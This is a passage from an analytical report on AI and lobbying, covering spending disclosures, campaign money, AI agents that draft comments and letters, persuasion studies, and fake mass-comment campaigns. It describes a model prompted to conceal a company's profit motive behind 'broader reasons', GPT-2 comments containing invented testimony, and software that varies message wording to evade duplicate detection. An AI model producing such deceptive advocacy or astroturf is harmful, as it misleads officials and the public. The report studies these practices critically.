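Some of the growth in lobbying spending concerns issues other than AI regulation. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified work. Its report for that quarter lists military procurement and its acceptable use policy among its lobbying issues. A company in a dispute with a government customer would lobby about it even if no one were proposing to regulate AI.

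The sums are also small for companies of this size. Together the six spent about $64 million in 2025, or 1.2 per cent of the $5.33 billion that LegiList counts for all federal lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Either company could afford many times a $2 million quarterly budget, so its lobbying is probably limited by how many people it trusts to speak for it and how much time officials will give them, rather than by money. Agents can do more to make up for a shortage of trusted people than for a shortage of officials' time.

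### How many lobbyists work on AI

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, identified 3,570 people in House lobbying disclosures who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. That was 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022.

They also counted 6,110 pairs of lobbyists and clients. This is a better measure of how much hiring is going on than the number of lobbyists, because a lobbyist with five AI clients counts as one person but five pairs.

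Both counts include anyone who mentioned AI once, even if they lobbied mostly on tax that year. Truthout reported that large defence contractors such as Honeywell had added AI to lobbying they already did on military budgets. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that their search can also undercount, because it misses a client that lobbied for data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure".

Estimates of the money spent on AI lobbying are rougher, because a lobbying report does not divide its total by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) gave a figure of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent from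 a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than Bloomberg Government's record for the end of that year, so the two estimates cannot rest on the same method.

Companies and their trade groups account for 82 per cent of the lobbyist-client pairs. The other 18 per cent includes universities and unions as well as advocacy groups, so groups that lobby for the public's safety or privacy must account for less than 18 per cent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists who reported work on AI.

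Tax law also limits how much charities can lobby. A US charity that opts for the tax code's fixed limits may spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. Anthropic spent nearly twice that from April to June 2026. Comments on agency rules do not count towards the charity's limit, so it can put as much work into them as its staff or AI agents allow.

Most of the organisations that tally lobbying disclosures campaign for tighter limits on corporate influence. Their explanations call for more caution than their figures, which anyone can check against the public filings. Issue One, for example, writes of companies "buying their way into the room", but a spending total cannot establish that the money bought access.

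### Election money and the split within the industry

Stigler thought that politicians exchange regulation for votes and campaign resources. AI agents cannot provide campaign resources, but AI companies and their executives can. The quarterly lobbying reports leave out this campaign money. Much of it goes to super PACs, which report to the Federal Election Commission. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

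Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign finance law, found that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups before the November 2026 midterm elections. Dark money groups spend on elections without disclosing their donors. The total is nearly three times what the six companies reported for federal lobbying in all of 2025. It excludes the $25 million that, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to President Trump's super PAC.

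The donors disagreed about how to regulate AI. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. It supports a single, light national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety and transparency rules. That group opposes preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, unless a strong federal standard replaces them. Both groups support Democrats and Republicans.

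The same division appears in lobbying. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, among the companies pressing for blanket preemption. Bloomberg Government describes the wider industry's position more mildly, as a preference for one federal standard. Both descriptions can be true, since a federal standard can be strict or nearly empty, and a company can ask for one without saying which it means.

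The money is heavily weighted against regulation, but Anthropic's $20 million is an exception, and a POGO article notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The split among AI companies weakens the idea of a single industry capturing its regulator, but either side could still capture it. Anthropic may support safety rules because it thinks AI is dangerous, because it already does the testing they would require and its rivals would have to catch up, or both. Its donation would look the same in each case. The motives of a company that opposes state laws are also unclear, since it may honestly believe that 50 sets of rules would serve nobody.

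Counting winning candidates would not show what the money achieved, because super PACs often choose candidates who are already likely to win, and many seats in Congress are so safe for one party that the primary decides them. A fair test would compare similar races with and without the spending, but it would miss legislators who dropped a bill because they saw a super PAC attack a colleague, and so never became targets.

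### Influence that the reports do not capture

Each state has its own lobbying disclosure law, so there is no single national total for state lobbying. Federal figures may also include some state lobbying without listing it separately. A company can calculate its LDA expenses using the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes work on state bills but excludes some contacts with federal officials. Two companies that each report $1 million may therefore have counted different activities.

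Funded research is harder to trace. Since a published report is not a lobbying contact, a company can pay a think tank to write one without disclosing the payment under the LDA. If the company's lobbyists then give the report to a senator, they have to list the subject but not who paid for the report. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about university research.

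Tanglis and O'Grady give an example from electricity regulation of work that lobbying data does not include. Data centre companies have an interest in the rules of PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. A former chairman of the federal energy regulator now has a consulting firm that represents a data centre trade group in PJM's stakeholder process.

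The European Union's Transparency Register covers replies to public consultations and the preparation of position papers, both of which the LDA largely leaves out. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the technology industry's entries in 2025 and found a total of €151 million a year, with Meta highest at about €10 million. But organisations in the register estimate their yearly costs and count their lobbyists by working time, so an AI agent that writes forty consultation replies would not raise the number of lobbyists reported in either Brussels or Washington.

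None of these records shows whether lobbying worked. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* links the companies' spending to friendlier federal policy, including the end of a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, which makes such chips, increased its lobbying about sevenfold in the year before. But the president also had his own reasons for ending the ban, and companies tend to lobby hardest when they feel threatened. POGO described public criticism of the industry growing as spending rose, and cited a count by the American Action Forum, a nonprofit, of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. Anthropic's lobbying grew fastest while its relations with the administration were at their worst.

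## How AI agents track rules, draft filings and tailor outreach

Lobbying reports give dollar totals and subjects, but they don't describe how lobbyists do their work. The best evidence on what AI agents can do comes from a few experiments, from companies that sell agents to lobbyists, and from people in Congress who receive AI-written drafts. The companies' accounts are the most detailed, but they also serve as advertising.

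The work has seven steps, from finding a new bill to answering the official who wrote back.

| Step | What the agent starts from | What it does | What it produces | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect bills and dockets | Legislature websites, the Federal Register, hearing recordings | Downloads new text and compares it with the last version | A list of new and changed documents | Misses a late committee amendment |
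| Judge relevance | The text and a description of the client | Decides whether the text could affect the client | Yes or no, with a reason | Overlooks an effect that lies in a definition, or raises hundreds of false alarms |
| Estimate the stakes | The client's costs and the bill's prospects | Multiplies the likely cost by the chance of passage | A ranking | Puts a precise figure on a guess |
| Draft a comment or amendment | The text, existing law, the client's goal | Writes, then checks its citations | A filing or replacement wording | Uses the wrong legal term, or argues against the client |
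| Choose whom to approach | Committee lists, votes, donations, past contacts | Ranks officials by their power over the text and likely sympathy | A contact list | Picks the sponsor when someone else controls the wording |
| Write to that person | The official's record and district | Selects the arguments that fit | An email or short brief | Invents a local fact, or tells two offices different things |
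| Follow up | Replies, new versions, votes | Compares the result with the goal | New drafts and a report to the client | Mistakes a polite reply for support |

Mistakes carry forward from one step to the next. If an agent got each of seven steps right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all seven right only about 70 per cent of the time. A person who checks the work partway through can stop an early error from reaching an official's inbox.

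### Finding the text in time

Lobbyists can find most federal rules in the Federal Register, but state bills are scattered across 50 legislatures with different websites and calendars. Three people who had lobbied in Nevada as high-school students founded the start-up Fed10 in 2025 to deal with this problem. YesPress' promotional profile *Fed10 Turned Lobbying Into Software* (2026) traces the idea to one of their bills, which died after a committee changed it at the last minute and the consultants they were paying missed the change.

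Fed10 says its agents read every bill in all 50 state legislatures and Congress and sort the bills into threats and opportunities for each client. They then draft amendments and list whom to call and what to say. The company says its software does in seconds what takes a $500-an-hour policy consultant days.

The reading part of this claim is plausible, because AI has made reading cheap. According to YesPress, American legislatures introduce well over 100,000 bills in a busy year. Reading 100,000 bills at ten minutes each would take a person about 16,700 hours, which is a year's work for eight people. If a model cost $10 for every million tokens it read (a token is about three-quarters of an English word) and the average bill were 10,000 tokens long, reading them all once would cost $10,000. YesPress reports that large companies can pay a lobbying firm more than $30,000 a month.

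It is harder to check whether the agents catch what matters. Fed10 says it caught a bill that would have cost a client $10 million a year, but that doesn't show how many bills the agents missed. A client could find out only by paying people to search the same legislatures by hand, which is the expense the product is meant to replace.

Speed probably matters more than coverage. According to the Fed10 profile, a bill can sit untouched for weeks and then be amended and voted on in committee within 48 hours. Vendors also process hearings, because members often discuss a change aloud before anyone publishes the new wording. Fish, founder of the competitor OneGov, says its agents watch bills in all 50 states, write impact analyses and turn live committee audio into searchable transcripts. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, from ChatGPT's early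 days, already described lobbying firms that used AI to monitor and transcribe hearings.

Legislators can use the transcripts too. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* quotes Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, as saying that they let her "be in more places at one time". Vermont legislators have no paid staff, so the tool may help them more than a company that could already afford to send someone to each hearing.

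### Deciding which bills matter to a client

Nay tested GPT-3.5 on matching bills to companies in January 2023. The model received each bill's official title, summary and subjects, along with the company's description of itself. It first shortened any summary too long to process at once, and it had to explain each answer and state its confidence.

GPT-3.5 scored 75.1 per cent, getting only 20 more cases right than it would have by always answering that the bill didn't matter. OpenAI's previous model scored 52.2 per cent, much worse than always giving that answer.

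The results don't really support Nay's view that GPT-3.5's confidence scores were relatively well calibrated. The model gave a confidence score above 90 per cent in 433 of the 485 cases and was right in 79 per cent of them. It must have got only about 22 of the other 52 right.

The improvement between two models released within a year of each other was a better guide to future performance than either model's score. Nay expected accuracy to rise if models had the full text of bills and companies' internal data, which were costly or unavailable in the experiment. Current models can easily read a whole bill, and a company can give its own agents product plans and compliance costs that a vendor serving many clients may never see.

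Accuracy is also a poor measure of this task when the agent reads every bill and few are relevant. Suppose 200 of 100,000 bills matter to a client. An agent that marked every bill irrelevant would be 99.8 per cent accurate but useless. An agent that found all 200 but wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would send the client 1,996 false alarms, about ten for every relevant bill. A buyer needs to know how many relevant bills the agent missed and how many irrelevant ones it flagged, which a single accuracy score doesn't show.

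To rank the relevant bills, an agent has to estimate what each would cost the company and how likely it is to pass. Suppose one bill would cost $10 million a year and has a 5 per cent chance of becoming law, which gives it an expected cost of $500,000 a year. A rule that would cost $400,000 a year and has a 90 per cent chance has an expected cost of $360,000, so the company should work on the bill first. But if the bill's chance is really 2 per cent, its expected cost falls to $200,000 and the order reverses. Nobody knows that chance well enough to be sure of the order, so an agent can put the company's effort in the wrong place even if its arithmetic is correct.

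People who do this work seem to want help with it. In FiscalNote's *2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (2026), respondents picked predictive analytics as the technology, other than AI, most likely to affect their organisations. FiscalNote sells such forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

### Drafting comments and amendments

Nay's experiment also shows how much a draft depends on the instructions. When the model wrote the letter backing Medicare price negotiation on a drug company's behalf, Nay had asked it for changes that would make the bill better for the company but had not described what the company wanted. In a new prompt, Nay told the model that companies generally do not want regulation, that this one wanted to maximise profit, and that the letter should not admit this. The new prompt included the line "Say that you are suggesting the changes for broader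 reasons".

The model complied. In its second letter, it still praised the bill but asked Medicare to consider research, manufacturing and marketing costs when negotiating prices. That would tend to raise prices, and the model presented the change as a matter of fairness. Human lobbyists write such letters all the time, but here the real motive is written in the agent's instructions, which provide the evidence of intent that claims of capture usually lack.

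By the summer of 2026, AI drafting had become routine in Congress. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, described an amendment to the annual defence bill from the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna. The public summary contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded" because an aide had pasted in a chatbot's answer. Luna said most staff use such tools. Another Republican aide said he used Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills.

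House guidance lets staff use a chatbot to help with a bill but not to finalise legislation. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which they had been enforced.

Outside groups also send in AI-written bills. Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying': AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* summarises an August 2026 Politico report in which an anonymous source described these groups "going to Claude or ChatGPT to draft the legislative language itself". The drafts go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text. According to Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, a person who had advised the office on AI told Politico that its lawyers now spend longer repairing AI-written bills than they would need to write them from scratch.

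Small drafting errors can be expensive. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of money that could reach people as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and said that AI would miss the differences. A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax bill by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone in the 22 per cent tax bracket only $220. An exclusion leaves certain income out of the calculation, and a grant can reach people who owe no tax. A bill that uses the wrong word may still read perfectly well. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) also mentions incorrect citations, and staff told the Post that chatbots occasionally invent bills.

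AI does not explain all of the office's trouble. Its head, Warren Burke, testified that it prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, according to Stan. That is about 670 documents for each of the 78 lawyers it has now. The number of lawyers has grown by 59 per cent since the Congress of 2019 and 2020, but their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent, and 58 per cent of them have less than ten years' service. Gizmodo reports that requests in 2025 were 72 per cent higher than two years earlier. These totals do not separate AI-written drafts from the rest, and the claim about repair time comes from one unnamed adviser. Politico spoke to eight current and former officials, so its report is credible, but nobody has published the hours spent on repairs.

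TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) traces the drafts' failure to a change that predates AI. In the decades after the Second World War, members and their staff first agreed on what a tax bill should do. The chief drafter, Ward Hussey, then questioned them about side effects and alternatives before writing the text. The House tax committee stopped working this way in the mid-1990s, when it began to require statutory language before members met to decide on changes. A chatbot that turns one sentence into a bill skips Hussey's questions. The post suggests AI could help if staff used it to work through those questions over several rounds. An agent could do that today if its user were willing to answer them.

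So far the increase in drafts does not seem to have changed what Congress does. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, found that members and staff had widely adopted AI, but that this had not changed the bills members proposed or made them more productive. The drafting office could still be overloaded, because many of the extra drafts may never be introduced. In one Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills and members introduced only 10,564.

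The more serious risk is that text bypasses the drafting office. Priestley told McQue that policy staff worried about lobbyists handing an AI-written amendment directly to a committee chair. If the chair accepts it without sending it to the legislature's lawyers, it could become law without any lawyer having read it. She did not know of a case where this had happened. A company with experienced lawyers has less to fear than a small advocacy group, since its amendment would probably be competent. But a competent amendment that quietly narrows a definition may be worse for the public than a clumsy one that somebody notices.

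Drafting mistakes matter less in comments on agency rules. The agency's lawyers write the final text, so a wrong term in a comment does not become law, though it may give the agency a reason to ignore the point. It is harder to find an objection that the agency has to answer. In the ozone case, an agent could have repeated EPA's cost calculation for smaller groups of states and filed the clear, specific objection that Justice Barrett could not find in the record, while long, fluent comments without that kind of analysis would have made no difference.

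There is little evidence on how well AI does policy work inside government. In June 2026 the director of the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for members of Congress, told a House committee about the service's trials of AI for summarising bills. Govly's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026) describes the results as limited. Summarising a bill is easier than drafting an amendment, but the service's summaries must also be neutral, which a lobbyist's draft need not be.

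### Choosing officials and writing to them

An agent chooses whom to approach by combining public records. Congressional Data Coalition's *Apogee* describes a product that connects legislative records with election and lobbying disclosure data. The Coalition's *MyCapitol.ai, a digital advocacy platform* describes another that tracks which subjects donors and lobbyists are active on and uses Claude to draft bill text, letters and briefs. Both products are for advocates and congressional staff. One of MyCapitol.ai's creators had the idea while working in the Senate, where she saw that industry lobbyists were much better than other groups at finding the right people.

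Public records show who sits on a committee, but seldom which aide is rewriting a particular section of a bill this week. Private records may be more useful. One congressional aide exported his phone contacts and years of text messages to a personal Claude account and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, what he had pitched to them and how each exchange had gone. When his boss wanted to do a television interview about surveillance law, Claude immediately found a contact, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A lobbying firm could do the same with records of twenty years of meetings with officials. The software would be cheap, but a competitor could not buy the firm's history with those officials.

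Agents also make it quick to write a different letter to each official. Gongwer, a statehouse news service that sells AI tools, describes tailoring one argument to many rural and urban legislators and cutting drafting time from hours to minutes. A company that opposes a tax on data centres, for example, might write to a rural member about construction jobs and to an urban member about the cost of online services. But aides talk to each other, and they could notice if the company promised the rural member that a data centre would stay small and boasted to the urban member about its size. A single generic letter would avoid that contradiction.

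In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model, wrote the other half. The researchers compared how often legislators replied, on the theory that offices would not waste time answering a machine. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the response rates were statistically indistinguishable on three issues. On the other three, legislators answered the AI emails less often, but only by 2 per cent on average.

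This is good evidence that offices could not reliably tell AI letters from human ones, even though the model, GPT-3, was primitive by today's standards. It had trouble arguing a conservative position on gun control without contradicting itself, a mistake newer models rarely make. But a reply is a weak sign of influence, because an office may answer a letter politely and the legislator may still vote the other way. The emails were also written as if they came from members of the public, whom legislators have a reason to answer, whereas a company's lobbyist writes under the company's name to an office that already knows what the company wants.

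The result may also not hold today because aides now use AI writing tools themselves, and some say they can recognise the style. In 2020 few would have suspected a machine of writing to them. If offices respond by trusting all written mail less, everyone will gain less from sending more letters. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that agencies might begin to ignore comments because they cannot tell which are real.

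More recent experiments have measured persuasion directly, but on the public. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate a topic online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4 per cent of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. This suggests that tailoring arguments to a person makes them more persuasive.

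In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalising arguments increased persuasion much less than additional training or better prompts did. Their three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27 per cent. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

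The second study's finding on personalisation deserves more weight because the study is larger and covers far more issues. The finding also fits lobbying better, since detailed information has always been the main thing a lobbyist can offer. Neither study shows that an agent can change an official's position. The participants were ordinary people in short conversations, often about subjects they had not thought about much. A committee aide who has worked on a bill for a year knows the counter-arguments and will soon hear from the other side. Officials also have to defend their decisions to colleagues and voters. An inaccurate claim that persuades a participant in an experiment could make an aide distrust a lobbyist for years.

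AI companies could influence officials through the chatbots that officials use. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy, in which 27 per cent said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. A company could train its chatbot to describe AI regulation unfavourably, and an aide who asked a neutral question would receive the company's argument without knowing it. Priestley worries about this, but when she asked a model about the harms of AI, she was surprised that it gave her evidence that AI was risky.

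One legislator's test cannot rule out a more subtle slant. But a company would take a large risk by adding one, because researchers can ask several companies' models the same question and compare the answers. Still, a slant would be especially valuable to AI developers, because no other industry makes the tool that officials use to research how to regulate it.

### Following up after the first letter

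After the first letter, an agent has to read the replies, compare each new version of the bill with what the client asked for, and decide what to do next. Software is well suited to comparing versions, because a tired person may miss a change from "shall" to "may" that can turn a duty into an option. Judging replies is harder. An office sends "The congressman appreciates your input" to everybody, and an agent that counts it as progress will mislead the client.

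Some products already automate part of this stage. In *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs* (2026), a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, the chief executive of the advocacy company CiviClick describes a tool that writes weekly reports for clients. The tool analyses the voting history of each legislator a campaign is trying to influence and recommends next steps. He said he did not expect firms to send the reports on without editing them.

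People still handle the meetings. Locke, a start-up that the investor Y Combinator backed in the summer of 2026, uses agents to analyse legislation and draft contract proposals, but it employs human lobbyists, who are responsible for the work from research to the first meeting and the funded contract. Locke says it reached annualised revenue of $500,000 within six weeks. It also describes a future in which government support depends on "what you make, not who you know", though its decision to employ lobbyists suggests that connections still matter.

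### How far lobbyists have adopted agents

In most reported uses, a person still approves each output. When ChatGPT was new, an official at the Public Affairs Council, a professional body for lobbyists and communications staff, told Bloomberg Government that her team was at the "getting our feet wet stage". By mid-2024 the council's members were using AI to write content, summarise bills, track legislation and map the people involved in an issue, according to the council's *Artificial Intelligence for Public Affairs* (2026). A person has to connect these separate tasks.

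Attitudes then changed quickly. In FiscalNote's *State of Government Affairs 2025* (2025), 57 per cent of respondents described their organisations as very open to AI, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. That rise is too large to dismiss, but the category covered organisations "actively seeking or using" new technology, so it does not show how many were using AI. FiscalNote also sells software, so its survey may have attracted people who like software.

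By January 2026 at least one Washington firm, Monument Advocacy, had a chief AI officer (Axios, *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, 2026). In June, Quorum's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) advertised new agents for public affairs work but described actual practice as a patchwork of lessons from people still experimenting. Quorum has an incentive to exaggerate adoption, so this description is probably fair. None of these accounts describes full automation, with many agents at work and people checking only a sample.

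AI companies' own use of lobbying agents matters most for the capture of AI regulation, and it is the hardest to see. OpenAI and Anthropic have the models, engineers and policy staff to build these agents themselves, so they would not need to buy anything from Fed10. US disclosure law does not require companies to report building or using them.

### What one campaign would cost

The estimate below is for a company that files one comment in each of 50 dockets and sends officials 500 tailored letters, ten for each docket. It assumes that a model costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes.

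For each comment, an agent reads two million tokens, because it returns to the proposed rule and supporting documents many times, and writes 100,000 tokens of notes and drafts, which costs $25. For each letter, it reads 100,000 tokens about the official and the issue and writes 10,000, which costs $1.50. The consultant charges $500 an hour, Fed10's comparison rate, and without the agent needs 20 hours for a comment and one hour for a letter. Reviewing the agent's work takes the consultant two hours for a comment and ten minutes for a letter.

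| Work | Consultant alone | Agent alone | Agent with consultant's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 comments | $500,000 | $1,250 | $51,250 |
| 500 letters | $250,000 | $750 | about $42,400 |
| Total | $750,000 | $2,000 | about $93,700 |

The hours and token counts are guesses, but even large errors in the second column would not change the main result. If the model cost ten times as much, the agent alone would still cost only $20,000. The campaign would also take far less of people's time. The consultant needs 1,500 hours to do everything, which is most of a working year. Reviewing takes about 183 hours, so one person could finish within a 60-day comment period even if all 50 dockets opened on the same day.

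About 98 per cent of the cost in the last column is the reviewer's time, so cheaper models would save almost nothing, and any large saving would have to come from less checking. Allowing 20 minutes for each comment and two minutes for each letter lowers the total to about $18,700. In that time a reviewer could notice that a letter supports the wrong side, but probably couldn't check the cost figures in a long technical comment. Nay expected companies to reduce human oversight over time, and these savings would tempt them to do so.

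The saving also depends on the drafts needing only light correction. If the complaint about AI-written bills also applied to comments, and repairing one took longer than the 20 hours needed to write one by hand, the agent would save nothing on the 50 comments. It would still save much of the work on the 500 letters, because a letter has less to get wrong.

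## Mass comment campaigns written with AI

In a mass comment campaign, one sponsor organises many identical or similar messages to persuade officials through volume, rather than through the arguments in tailored letters and technical comments. Federal agencies may not decide a rule by counting comments, but elected members of a local board or state legislature have reason to care about 20,000 emails that seem to come from voters.

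AI makes it easy to word every message differently, but it can't supply real people who agree with the sponsor. In several recent campaigns, people have denied sending messages that carried their names. Using AI to write a message is a separate act from signing it with someone's name without permission, although news reports often don't distinguish between the two.

### How a campaign is built

A company or trade group that wants to stop a rule usually hires a public affairs consultant, who hires a firm with software and a contact list. The firm contacts people on the list by email, text or advert and offers them a ready-made message to the officials in charge. When someone agrees, the software fills in their name and address and sends the message. Officials receive many letters from individuals, which need not identify who paid for the campaign.

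An honest campaign needs each person to approve the message sent in their name, and most people on any contact list will ignore the request. A firm that has promised its client a certain number of messages could save a lot of effort by sending them without asking, and an official reading them would see no difference from approved ones.

The software can also vary the wording. According to Futurism, the advocacy company CiviClick advertises an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text and unlimited subject lines and message bodies. Varying the text makes letters look personal and duplicates harder to find. Staff who receive 50,000 copies of one letter can group them and read it once, but a search for identical text won't group the letters if every copy differs by a few words.

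Campaigns could generate many versions of a comment long before chatbots. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* splits a sentence from a 2017 campaign into eight parts, each with three interchangeable phrases, such as "I strongly", "I want to" and "I'd like to". That gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions of one sentence. A comment made of two such sentences would have about 43 million versions.

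Word-swapping can be detected, however, because the parts always come in the same order. Once a researcher has worked out the interchangeable phrases, software can find every comment built from them, and the researcher Jeff Kao tied 1.3 million comments to that one campaign. A language model doesn't need a template. If asked for a thousand letters against a fee on gas heaters, it can write one about a pensioner's budget and another about a landlord's repairs, with no phrase in common. The letters would share an opinion, but that wouldn't distinguish them from letters by a thousand real opponents.

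A search for duplicates can therefore mistake identical letters signed by ten thousand members of a charity for a machine's work, and miss ten thousand unique letters submitted in the names of people who never wrote them.

### Fake comments before ChatGPT

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

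The broadband industry paid for more of the fake comments than any other sponsor identified in the press accounts. Common Dreams (2021) describes a $4.2 million campaign run through Broadband for America, a non-profit whose members included AT&T and Comcast. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect the details of potential customers, to recruit supporters of net neutrality repeal with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of them made up the responses. They produced about 8.5 million fake comments, or 39 per cent of the docket, at roughly 50 cents each. Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC* adds that the companies paid for half a million letters to Congress, and that the docket contained fake comments on both sides.

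The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and so did not conclude that they had broken New York law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Any sponsor who uses several layers of contractors can benefit in the same way, because a separate firm forges the names.

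Weiss cites estimates, based on text analysis, that fewer than 800,000 comments in the same docket were both unique and authentic, while the Attorney General's figures imply that about four million were not fake. Both can be right, because a real person who sends a form letter is authentic but not unique. An analyst who sees only the text can't tell that person's comment from a forged one.

The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two. It had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, so they cannot have been its original reason for wanting the repeal, though they may have made the decision easier to defend politically.

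None of this required AI. In October 2019, Weiss tested what AI would add, while Idaho was asking the federal government for permission to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a free OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar requests from other states. The model generated 179,034 different comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

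A program on an ordinary old laptop then opened the Medicaid comment form, pasted in a comment, clicked "Finish", waited a random time and started again. After 897 comments, the site seemed to block the laptop, so Weiss submitted the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. In just over four days, his program filed 55.3 per cent of all the comments in the docket. He then withdrew his comments and gave the agency a list of them so that it could ignore them.

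Weiss also asked people to tell the AI-written comments from human ones. The 108 judges had all passed a test on more obvious examples and earned a bonus for accuracy, but they classified only 49.63 per cent of the comments correctly, no better than guessing. The result has limits, because Weiss had discarded the worst half of the model's comments by hand and the judges were paid online workers who did not read comments for a living. But a current model would need much less sorting, and agency staff have no obvious way of recognising its comments by reading them.

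Some of the comments also contained invented evidence. One purported to come from a social worker with over 35 years' experience in Idaho and described families who could not get to appointments. An official who gives little weight to the number of comments might still take that kind of testimony seriously.

### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. In 2023 the district proposed changes to Rules 1111 and 1121, which cover these appliances. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* describes an October 2024 draft that would have required furnaces and water heaters in new buildings to be zero-emission by 2026.

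The version that reached the board in June 2025 was milder. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have had to raise electric heat pumps to 30 per cent of their heater sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036, and pay $50 to $500 for each gas unit they sold. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

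On 6 June the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them through CiviClick. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to establish where the emails came from, and Government Technology reprinted the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had already taken credit for the campaign in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said in the same interview that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. The district amended the rules halfway through, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Klink and CiviClick ran the campaign again and got three times as many emails.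 If the total covers both rounds, the first produced about 5,000 emails and the second about 15,000.

These totals are not suspicious in themselves. At most 4 per cent of the people contacted would have had to respond, and people who had joined earlier campaigns might well do so.

Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. That is a good reason to ask whether the gas company paid, but California Strategies has more than 100 clients, including a landlords' association, and Klink also runs his own firm.

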